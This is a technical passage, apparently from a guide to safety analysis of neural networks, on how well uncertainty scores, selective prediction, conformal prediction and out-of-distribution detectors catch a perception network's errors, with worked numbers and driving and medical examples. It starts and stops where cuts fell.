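A bigger problem is that a monitor's misses may not be independent across frames. Suppose a monitor had a 90% chance of flagging each of the 12 frames in which Yang and Wang's network missed the pedestrian. If its misses were independent, it would miss all 12 only once in a trillion events. But the same sun shines into the camera in every frame, and if glare also causes the monitor to fail, it can miss all 12. Every car with the same software has the same weakness, so many westbound cars can fail on the same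 evening.

Coverage also depends on the mix of causes. ISO's example is a hardware element that can fail as an open circuit, a short to ground or a short to high voltage, with safety mechanisms for only the first two. Total coverage depends on how common the third fault is, which is largely a property of the part. For a network, the mix depends on where and when people drive. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of the misses caused by partly hidden pedestrians but only 20% of those caused by glare, and there are no other causes. If glare causes 5% of the misses, coverage is 95%, which is above the medium level. Coverage falls to 59.5%, below even the low level, if glare causes half of them.

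The definition is worth borrowing, but the annex's levels are not evidence about a network. According to the Chinese guide, the levels apply to typical failures of conventional electrical and electronic components. ISO says that engineers may use the annex as a starting point but must support the coverage they claim with a proper rationale. For a failure detector, that means measuring the fraction of the network's own errors that it detects within the fault-tolerant time interval, at the operating threshold and separately for each important cause.

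### Does a human supervisor count?

A driver who sees the pedestrian and brakes has detected the failure and responded to it, so the driver belongs in M. In the 2018 draft, ratings 4 to 7 allow detection by the driver, while ratings 1 to 3 require automatic detection. The errata sheet shows that row 5 of the published scale still allows a response by the driver if it comes within the fault-tolerant time interval.

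Even a good driver may not change a failure's action priority. In VDA QMC's draft table, a failure with severity 10 and a frequency rating of 3 or more has high priority whenever its monitoring rating (M) is 4 or worse, and only automatic monitoring can lower that priority. The draft also gives a poor detection rating, 8, to factory inspections that rely on a person to verify the defect.

One reason for caution is that the driver has little time, only 1.3 seconds to start braking in the example above. A driver without assistance can start as soon as the pedestrian comes into view, but one who expects the car to brake must first notice that it isn't braking, and a silent failure gives no warning. Even when there is an alert, it may come too late, as NHTSA found in some of the Tesla crashes.

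The other reason is over-reliance. The better the network becomes, the longer the supervisor goes without having to intervene, and the harder it is to stay alert. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a trained operator sat at the wheel to watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. One crash isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but it shows why a team can't assume the supervisor will be attentive.

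A team that wants to count the driver as a means of detection therefore needs measurements on ordinary users who have had time to get used to the system. Tests in which people know a failure is coming will overstate how quickly they react.

People are more useful as detectors when they have time and do the task themselves. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the network's result can find a lesion the network missed, but one who sees a clean result first may search less carefully, and the review is then no longer independent. People can also contribute to D before release. A test driver who records every pedestrian the network missed is part of the test method, and so are the people who label the recordings.

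## Uncertainty estimates as failure detectors

Human supervisors are slow to notice silent failures, so engineers would like the network to produce its own warning. Researchers have developed many uncertainty estimates for this purpose, and a failure detector can use any of them as its suspicion score. The estimates that take the least computation need only the softmax shares, while others need several networks instead of one. An estimate that takes more computation should get a better monitoring rating only if it flags more of the wrong outputs.

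### Scores from a single run

The baseline is the simple detector described earlier, which subtracts the largest softmax share, also called the maximum softmax probability, from 1:

$$u = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

It needs no extra run of the network, as *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) points out. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) calls it a strong baseline despite overconfidence.

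Predictive entropy uses all the shares instead of only the largest:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero bits when one class has 100% of the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. For example, shares of 50/50/0 and 50/25/25 both have a baseline score of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits. With only two classes, entropy and the baseline always rank outputs the same way, so entropy can't catch anything that the baseline misses.

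Neither score helps detect the error on the glare image that the three-class network labelled "empty road" with a share of 99.1%. The entropy of that output is only 0.08 bits, out of a possible 1.58.

Both scores also depend on a single set of weights. Training could have produced many other sets that fit the training images equally well but give different answers for a new image. Several estimators are designed to measure that disagreement.

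### Scores from several versions of a network

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout, a method from 2016, they leave it on and run each image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. They then average the softmax outputs and compute the entropy of the average, or measure how much the runs differ.

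A deep ensemble, introduced in 2017, consists of several complete networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, so their final weights differ. Every image goes through all the networks, and the simplest way to measure their disagreement is to count votes. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of networks that outline organs in medical scans, scores each point by the fraction of five models that disagree with the majority label. If four models label a point as liver and one labels it as kidney, the score is 0.2.

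The Laplace approximation creates the different versions from one trained network:

1. Developers measure how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values.
2. They treat each weight as uncertain, with a bell curve centred on its trained value. The curve is wide in directions where the loss hardly changes and narrow where it rises steeply.
3. They draw several sets of weights from these curves and average the resulting outputs.

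*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that this method needs no retraining, but that the first step is difficult. That step requires the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For a network with 25 million weights, the Hessian has 625 trillion entries, so developers approximate it or apply the method only to the last layer.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

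Using several versions of a network makes it possible to examine why an output is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More training data could reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

The standard method splits the entropy of the averaged output into two parts. For $M$ ensemble members with class shares $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average $\bar{p}$,

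$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

The expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the ensemble members. The mutual information is the total entropy minus the expected entropy, and it is zero when all members assign the same probabilities. The table shows this split, in bits, for four members and two classes, "pedestrian" and "empty road".

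| Members' outputs | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two say 100/0, two say 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All say 99/1 and are wrong | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When all four members assign 50/50 probabilities, their outputs indicate that the image is ambiguous. The figure might be a person or a post, and a sharper camera would help more than extra training images. When the members make confident but conflicting predictions, the training data did not settle which it is, so more images of this kind should help. The total entropy is the same in both cases, so a monitor that uses it flags both.

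If all four members are 99% sure of the same wrong answer, the total uncertainty and both its parts are low, and the failure stays silent. This can easily happen because the members learn from the same images, with the same missing labels.

A monitor that used only mutual information would also miss the 50/50 case, where the network's answer is no better than a coin toss. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system that withholds its riskiest outputs should rank them by the sum of their true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A team looking for errors should therefore be wary of a monitor advertised as measuring only epistemic uncertainty.

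The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention. Blur in a camera image is aleatoric for a network that sees only that image, but adding a radar input might resolve the ambiguity.

### Evidential and distance-based scores

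Other methods try to obtain similar information from one run of one network. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of $K$ classes instead of softmax shares. In the original version from 2018, developers add 1 to each amount and use the total $S$ to compute the class shares and an uncertainty score:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

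The values $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible set of class shares. A large total concentrates it around one set, and a small total spreads it out. With three classes:

| Evidence | Class shares | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 0, 0 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.03 |
| 97, 97, 97 | 33% each | 0.01 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33% each | 1 |

The last two rows have the same shares, so the baseline gives them the same score. The evidential score is meant to distinguish an image that resembles all three classes from one that resembles none.

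Distance-based methods compare an image with the training data. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis method computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and their typical spread $\Sigma$, then measures how far the new image's features $f$ lie from the nearest class:

$$d = \min_c\, (f - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_c)$$

If there is one feature and its standard deviation is 2, an image 6 units from the nearest average is 3 standard deviations away, so $d = 3^2 = 9$. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) trains the network to place images near their class centres. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates the density of training images in each part of the feature space.

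A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input, but the network can still be wrong when the distance is small. For example, an image halfway between two neighbouring classes can be close to both averages, and the network may choose the wrong class.

### What the estimates cost

| Estimate | Extra preparation | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, entropy | None | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | Many more runs |
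| Deep ensemble | Training several networks | One run per extra member |
| Laplace, last layer only | Fitting the curves after training | Sampling the last layer |
| Evidential network | Training with a different loss | Almost none |
| Distance-based | Fitting class averages or densities, sometimes with special training | Usually one run and the distances |

*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) gives typical settings for such comparisons: three networks for an ensemble and 20 runs for Monte Carlo dropout.

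The extra runs can take too long in a car. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, three ensemble members run one after another take 30, which just fits. Twenty dropout runs take 200, so the monitor could check only about one frame in six. More processors would shorten the delay but raise the cost. Any delay also uses up part of the 1.3 seconds the car has to start braking in the earlier example.

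### Do costly estimates find more errors?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the broadest comparison on familiar images, found little benefit from the extra computation. It reimplemented 19 methods and compared 18 of them on ImageNet, leaving out DUQ because of memory and stability problems. The researchers started every method from the same pretrained network design, tuned each one separately and repeated the training with five random seeds. They then computed each score's AUROC for finding wrong outputs.

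Most methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, scored within 0.014 of the softmax baseline, and newer methods did no better than those two. The comparison favored methods that produce several outputs per image, because Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 ways of turning those outputs into a score and used the best.

An AUROC difference of 0.014 is small in practice. Suppose the baseline has an AUROC of 0.86 and the suspicion scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the baseline detects about 60% of the errors. Raising the AUROC to 0.874 increases this to about 63%. That would hardly justify a better monitoring rating, especially if the monitor also becomes slower.

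The results also confirm that better calibration does not necessarily improve error detection. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling greatly reduced the expected calibration error but ranked errors no better than the baseline. The Mahalanobis method, which Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned to detect corrupted images, failed to distinguish right from wrong outputs on ordinary images.

Two evidential methods ranked errors considerably better than the baseline, but their networks were less accurate. When Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy, the advantage disappeared.

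Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless call deep ensembles the gold standard. They base their quality ratings on calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so their view doesn't contradict the benchmark. An ensemble can also be more accurate than a single network because averaging cancels some of its members' errors. In a worksheet, this gain in accuracy supports a better frequency rating but not a better monitoring rating.

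Newer results show that the baseline isn't always good enough. *SpatialUQ* (2026) compared failure detectors on chest X-rays and counted an output as a failure if its Brier score exceeded a threshold. Confidence and entropy performed poorly, and even worse when only the most severe errors counted. Monte Carlo dropout also got worse under the stricter definitions, while the study's proposed method stayed close to the ensemble. A high Brier score isn't the same as a wrong label, so the two studies measure somewhat different things. But severe errors matter most in an FMEA, and a good average result can hide poor detection of them.

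Rankings also don't transfer reliably between datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Most methods again came within 0.02 of the baseline, but their order changed considerably. For ranking errors, the correlation between the two orders was only 0.515, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A team therefore can't choose a monitor for road images based on its CIFAR-10 rank.

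Published results can also leave out objects that a network misses entirely, because these objects have no score. *IMPACT-Seg* excludes missed organs from its detection metrics and reports them separately as undetectable failures. A team should count these failures as undetected errors when it calculates the detected fraction.

An ensemble could help here if at least one member detected the pedestrian, because the monitor could flag the disagreement. If every member missed the pedestrian, the monitor would have no disagreement to flag.

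### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would help engineers decide what to do about a flagged output. High epistemic uncertainty would suggest missing training data, and high aleatoric uncertainty would suggest a poor image.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that the standard split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not achieve this in practice. They computed both parts for 12 methods on ImageNet, and the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 for every method. Images with a high aleatoric score almost always had a high epistemic score too, so the second score added little information. *VOLTA* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of four methods, in which ensembles best separated the two parts. Ensembles may well be better than the alternatives, but their two scores were still strongly correlated in the ImageNet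 test.

Paplhám and colleagues object that a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates doesn't prove that the method has failed to separate the two. If a network makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images, the true values rise and fall together, and accurate estimates should too.

They propose a more direct test based on regret, which is the network's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. Suppose 60% of people label an image "cat" and 40% "dog". The best predictor chooses "cat" and is wrong 40% of the time. A network that chooses "dog" is wrong 60% of the time, so its regret is 20 percentage points. The unavoidable 40% error is aleatoric, and the extra 20 points are epistemic. This calculation needs images that many people have labelled.

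Mucsányi and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They compared the models' epistemic scores with the disagreement among human labellers and found a correlation of at most 0.45, well below 0.78, so they concluded that the data could explain only part of the overlap. Errors in the epistemic scores could have made the true correlation look weaker, though. The standard split probably mixes the two uncertainties, but the correlation alone can't show by how much.

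Paplhám and colleagues then tested 14 methods on images with repeated human labels. The methods ranked very differently by regret than by two common substitutes, which are how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs and how well it chooses which images to label next. Some methods were near the top by one measure and near the bottom by another. A supplier's claim that a monitor "measures epistemic uncertainty well" therefore means little unless the supplier names the task used to test it.

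The formula used to measure disagreement seems to matter less. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) got similar results with mutual information and with the variance of the softmax probabilities.

### The dispute over evidential networks

Evidential networks are attractive for cars because they need only one run per image, but critics argue that their score $u$ does not measure epistemic uncertainty at all. Training labels give the class of each image but not the amount of evidence the network should have, so the training method has to supply that amount in some other way.

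In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared evidential networks' uncertainty estimates with how much predictions vary when the training data change. They measured this variation by training an ordinary network on each of 100 training sets drawn from the same artificial source. The evidential networks' estimates differed substantially from the measured variation, especially where there were no training data.

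Networks trained with one common evidential method reported almost no uncertainty in their predictions unless Jürgens and colleagues added a penalty for certainty. With the penalty, the overall amount of uncertainty a network reported depended on the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, which the developer chose. They call this an "uncertainty budget".

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived what a wide class of these methods would learn from unlimited data. If $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for image $x$, the ideal result for a common version is

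$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\eta_k(x)$$

The true probabilities add up to 1, so the total is always $S = K + 1/\lambda$. With three classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, $S$ is 103 and $u$ is 0.029 for every familiar image. True epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero with unlimited data. Because $u$ is the same for every familiar image, it also can't rank wrong outputs above correct ones.

Real networks never reach this ideal, but Shen and colleagues saw similar behaviour. As they added training data, accuracy improved while the epistemic scores of the evidential networks stayed almost constant. They conclude that the methods mainly detect unfamiliar inputs, because they learn to output a large total for images like the training data.

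When Mucsányi and colleagues increased the training data from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average epistemic score of the original evidential method fell from 0.296 to 0.083. This drop doesn't show that the method measures epistemic uncertainty correctly, because its aleatoric score also fell, from 1.701 to 0.716, and more training data can't make the images less ambiguous.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the method in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, but accept that it uses a single set of weights and so doesn't represent uncertainty about them. They interpret $u$ as "distributional uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given input. This gives the score a clearer meaning but concedes the critics' main point. Another defense, *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), derives a new training objective from probability theory and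 proves a bound on the model's error on new data, but such a bound doesn't establish what fraction of errors the score will flag.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) agree that the standard method confuses the two uncertainties. Their version, in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, separately estimates how common similar inputs are in the training data and reduces the evidence for rare ones. Shen and colleagues instead train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to imitate the range of those networks' predictions. In their tests, this came close to the best performance both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at finding wrong outputs. It moves most of an ensemble's computation from the car to the training stage.

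*GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) combines several evidential outputs in one network and reduces the evidence for unusual inputs. On CIFAR-10, it detected misclassifications with an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 99.94, compared with 99.08 for an earlier evidential method. AUPR depends on how common the target cases are. The network was right 93.75% of the time, so if correct outputs are the target, random scores would already reach about 93.75. It is hard to work out what fraction of errors the method detects without the operating threshold and the number of errors missed.

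A more modest defence is that the score works well enough as a rule of thumb. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) treats evidential learning this way, as a useful approximation rather than an exact measurement. Jürgens and colleagues also accept that many tasks need only a relative score.

That is a reasonable defence for a failure detector, which only has to rank wrong outputs above correct ones. A team can measure how well $u$ ranks them without settling what $u$ means. But the team can't read a score of 0.03 as a 3% chance of error, or treat a low score as proof that the training data were sufficient. If developers retrain the network with a different $\lambda$, the same threshold may flag a different share of errors, so the team has to measure that share again.

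## Withholding doubtful outputs on familiar inputs

A network can misclassify an ordinary image. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 that mislabelled 708 of the 10,000 test images, and 133 of those errors were confusions between cats and dogs. The test images are of the same kind as the training images, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs should not flag them. A monitor has to find these errors with scores such as confidence or entropy.

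Selective prediction lets a model withhold its output when its confidence is too low, so something else has to take over. For example, a radiologist can read the scan, or a car might slow down. The results below come mostly from networks that give each image one label, so they don't cover cases where an object detector fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and withholding an answer costs 5. If the network has a 10% chance of being wrong, answering costs 10 on average, so it is cheaper to withhold. The break-even point is a 5% chance of error. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rejection rule. With an error cost $c_e$ and a rejection cost $c_r$, the system withholds its answer if

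$$1 - \max_k p_k > \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. A network that reports 0.96 but is right 85% of the time would still answer in this example, although it should withhold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Calibration therefore matters much more if a team calculates its threshold from costs than if it sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled images.

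The consequences of withholding an output are often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of disengaging an autopilot. They instead fix a tolerable error rate and let the network answer as many inputs as possible within that limit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse problem of fixing the share of inputs the network must answer and minimising the error rate among them.

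### Risk and coverage

Suppose a network processes 10,000 familiar inputs and gets 500 wrong. The system withholds the 1,000 outputs with the lowest confidence, and 300 of them are errors.

- The detected fraction is 300 / 500 = 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is 700 / 9,500 = 7.4%.
- The network still answers 9,000 inputs and gets 200 wrong, so the remaining error rate is 2.2%.

Researchers call the remaining error rate the selective risk and the share of inputs answered the coverage, which is 90% here. A supplier could truthfully advertise "90% coverage" for this monitor, and an FMEA team might mistake that for the medium level of diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262, although the monitor detects only 60% of the errors. The two kinds of coverage move in opposite directions, since a network that answers every input has 100% coverage in the first sense but detects no errors.

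The risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every coverage. Gogulapati's error counts for the softmax baseline give these points on it:

| Coverage | Errors among the answers | Selective risk | Detected fraction | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 283 | 3.1% | 60% | 6% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% | 86% | 15% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% | 94% | 25% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% | 99% | 46% |

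Raising the detected fraction from 60% to 94% produces about four times as many false alarms. A hospital might accept that, since the radiologist would read three scans in ten instead of all of them. In a car that processes 30 frames a second, even a false-alarm rate of 6% would flag more than one correct frame every second, so the car couldn't brake at every flag.

With a perfect suspicion score, a system would reject every error before any correct output. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real systems fall short of this. With 500 errors in 10,000 inputs, a perfect ranking would leave no errors at 90% coverage, so the gap in the invented example is 2.2 percentage points. A better suspicion score can't remove the part of such a gap that comes from ambiguous images and the network's limits.

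### Why the usual metrics mislead

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. However, a few confident errors can dominate it. If the single most confident output is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when the network answers one input, at least 50% when it answers two, and so on. With 10,000 outputs, that one error adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

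*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) examined the most confident errors of two methods on CIFAR-10 and found ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. The AURC had favoured the method with the lower accuracy and the worse ranking. An FMEA team might otherwise welcome the AURC's emphasis on confident errors, because those are the ones a monitor misses.

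The AUROC, like the detected fraction, does not depend on how many errors the network makes, so a more accurate classifier can score worse on failure detection. Suppose developers improve the network in the example so that it no longer makes 200 of the 300 flagged errors and 50 of the 200 unnoticed ones. If the system withholds the same 1,000 outputs as before, it detects 100 of the 250 remaining errors. The detected fraction falls from 60% to 40%, even though the number of silent failures also falls, from 200 to 150. This pattern is plausible because the errors that are easiest to flag may also be the easiest to fix.

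Sometimes the ranking actually gets worse. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network normally and another with CutMix, a method that pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised the accuracy on familiar images but worsened the AURC, even though higher accuracy by itself improves the AURC.

Traub and colleagues propose a metric called the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve). At each threshold it counts silent failures as a share of all inputs, not only of the answered ones, and then averages over the thresholds. For right-or-wrong errors it depends only on the accuracy and the AUROC:

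$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

A network with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014, or an average of 14 silent failures per 1,000 inputs. One with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 averages about 8. The AUGRC correctly ranks the second network higher despite its lower AUROC.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets. Like the AUROC, the AUGRC covers thresholds the product will never use, so it can't replace the detected fraction in the worksheet.

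### What finds more errors

Engineers might expect a sound prediction to hold when the image changes slightly. Kalita and Singh tested this idea in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026). They made six slightly altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it two degrees, blurring it or adding faint noise. Their consistency score combined how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

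The score was worse at detecting errors than softmax confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.819 across 16 combinations of network and dataset, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among outputs with a confidence of at least 0.9, where a confidence threshold is least useful, label stability was no better than guessing at detecting errors (0.508).

Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest raw scores and $\Delta$ the list of changes that an alteration causes in the raw scores. The label can change only if

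$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With raw scores of 8, 2 and 1, the gap is 6, so the alteration has to cause a change of at least 4.2. Whether a label flips therefore depends on the gap, which the original output already contains, and on the size of the change. Among images with similar gaps, the changes were about as large for correct outputs as for wrong ones (AUROC 0.515). Consistency did add information when noise or a deliberate attack had distorted the image, but these are no longer familiar inputs.

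Averaging worked better than checking for agreement. When Kalita and Singh averaged the predictions for mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, the AUROC on 14 CIFAR-10 networks rose from 0.920 to 0.939. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the detected fraction at a false-alarm rate of 10% would rise from about 76% to 82%. On another group of 13 networks, averaging only matched the baseline. Like Monte Carlo dropout, averaging needs extra runs for every image.

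Adding information from inside the network can help or hurt. Gogulapati combined confidence and entropy with the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. The AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881, and the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted outputs rose from 8 to 34. The result comes from one training run on one dataset, with a deliberately simple distance measure.

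Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that such distances mostly repeat what confidence already measures. Their method, CANARY, removes the main directions in which the features vary, then compares the remainder with correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It combines this comparison with confidence, giving the comparison only a small weight. Over 77 sets of altered or unusual images, CANARY raised the average AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network with the weakest baseline and by only 0.001 for one of the strongest. By the same bell-curve estimate, the larger gain means detecting two more errors in every hundred. CANARY can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, and such errors are probably common on familiar inputs.

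Monte Carlo dropout helped more in some of Traub and colleagues' tests. It cut the average number of silent failures per 1,000 inputs from 48.0 to 42.8 on wildlife photographs and from 8.1 to 5.6 on tissue slides, but made almost no difference on a third dataset. Because this average, the AUGRC, also improves when a model is more accurate, part of the gain may come from fewer errors instead of better detection.

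### Guaranteeing the remaining error rate

A team that measures a 2% error rate among answered test images can't be sure that the true rate is 2%, since the sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. It needs labelled images that developers did not use for training, called calibration images, and works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration images by confidence and try a threshold.
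2. Count the $m$ images that the network would answer and the $k$ errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a threshold that answers more images. Otherwise, try one that answers fewer.

The bound is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have only a small probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

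If the network answers 1,000 images without an error and $\delta$ is 0.001, this becomes $(1-b)^{1000} = 0.001$, so $b$ is about 0.7%. The method tries several thresholds, which makes a lucky result more likely, so it divides $\delta$ by the number of attempts.

The method guarantees, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, that the true error rate among answered inputs is no higher than the target. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a target of 1%, a 2017 network for CIFAR-10 could answer 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. ImageNet was much harder, and ResNet-50 could answer only 26% of its images even with a 2% target.

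In Gogulapati's newer experiment, the softmax baseline with a 5% target could answer 85% of the test images when calibrated on 1,000 images, but only 71% when calibrated on 250. The bounds were especially cautious because they had to hold simultaneously for 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same kind of binomial calculation to choose a rejection threshold on ImageNet.

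This guarantee doesn't set a minimum for the fraction of errors detected. At the 5% target with 1,000 calibration images, the baseline flagged 533 of the 708 errors, or 75%. Gogulapati's network could have met a 10% target by answering every test image and detecting no errors, because its overall error rate was 7.1%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of withholding an answer. In a common version, developers compute a score for each of $n$ calibration images, such as 1 minus the softmax probability of the correct class. To include the correct label at least 90% of the time, they use the $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$-th lowest score as the limit. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the limit.

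With 999 calibration images, the limit is the 900th lowest score. If that limit is 0.8, an image with shares of 60% for "pedestrian", 35% for "post" and 5% for "empty road" gets the set {pedestrian, post}, because only these two have a share of at least 20%. If a new image is drawn in the same way as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the limit. This guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, but a poor network will produce large sets.

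A system could answer only when the set contains one label, but the 90% figure doesn't apply to those answers alone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images get a single label, and all 100 sets that miss the correct label are among those 500. Then 20% of the single-label answers are wrong, even though 90% of all the sets contain the correct label.

Kalita and Singh used the same ranking argument to certify that an output would survive their six alterations, with at most a 5% chance that an image would be certified and still change its label. The guarantee held in all 84 runs, and the method certified 23% of the images. The certified outputs were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest, but the guarantee covers only stability, not correctness.

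### Why an average guarantee can fail in low sun

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to appear in any order. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method makes the stronger assumption that all images are independent draws from the same source.

Driving data easily violate both assumptions. If a team calibrates in summer and customers drive in winter, the new images differ from the calibration images. Successive video frames are also nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 20 drives contain far less evidence than 10,000 separate encounters. A bound calculated from those frames will be too optimistic.

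Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over all inputs, so, like good calibration, it can hide a cluster of errors. Suppose a monitor meets a target of 2% errors among answered frames, and low sun affects 2% of those frames. The network could be wrong in half of the low-sun frames and in about 1% of the others:

$$0.02 \times 50\% + 0.98 \times 1\% \approx 2\%$$

The guarantee would be correct, but a team couldn't use it as evidence for the low-sun row of the worksheet.

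The team can calibrate separately for low sun if it has enough labelled examples. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among answered low-sun images is below 1%, it needs 299 independent images with no errors, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. If there is one error, it needs more than 470 images. The team would have to repeat this for rain, darkness and every other cause in the worksheet.

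## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A team can collect labelled examples of low sun and rain and calibrate a monitor separately for each, but it can't do this for an object that nobody expected on the road. When a worksheet row lists "unfamiliar object" as the cause, engineers often propose an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data. Most of these detectors need no examples of the unexpected object.

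*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors can support a safety argument. It starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which engineers design a system, and gives three examples of traffic signs that a European car's network might get wrong. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare sign lies inside it but appears in only a few training images. A third sign is in the training data, but the network never learned it because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. An OOD detector should flag the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one, but it can't be expected to flag the third, since that sign is in the training data.

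### Scores from outputs

Softmax discards information that could help here: in the earlier example, raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 gave the same confidence as 1, −5 and −6. The maximum logit score keeps the difference by using the highest raw score (or logit) directly, which is 8 in one case and 1 in the other. The energy score combines all the raw scores:

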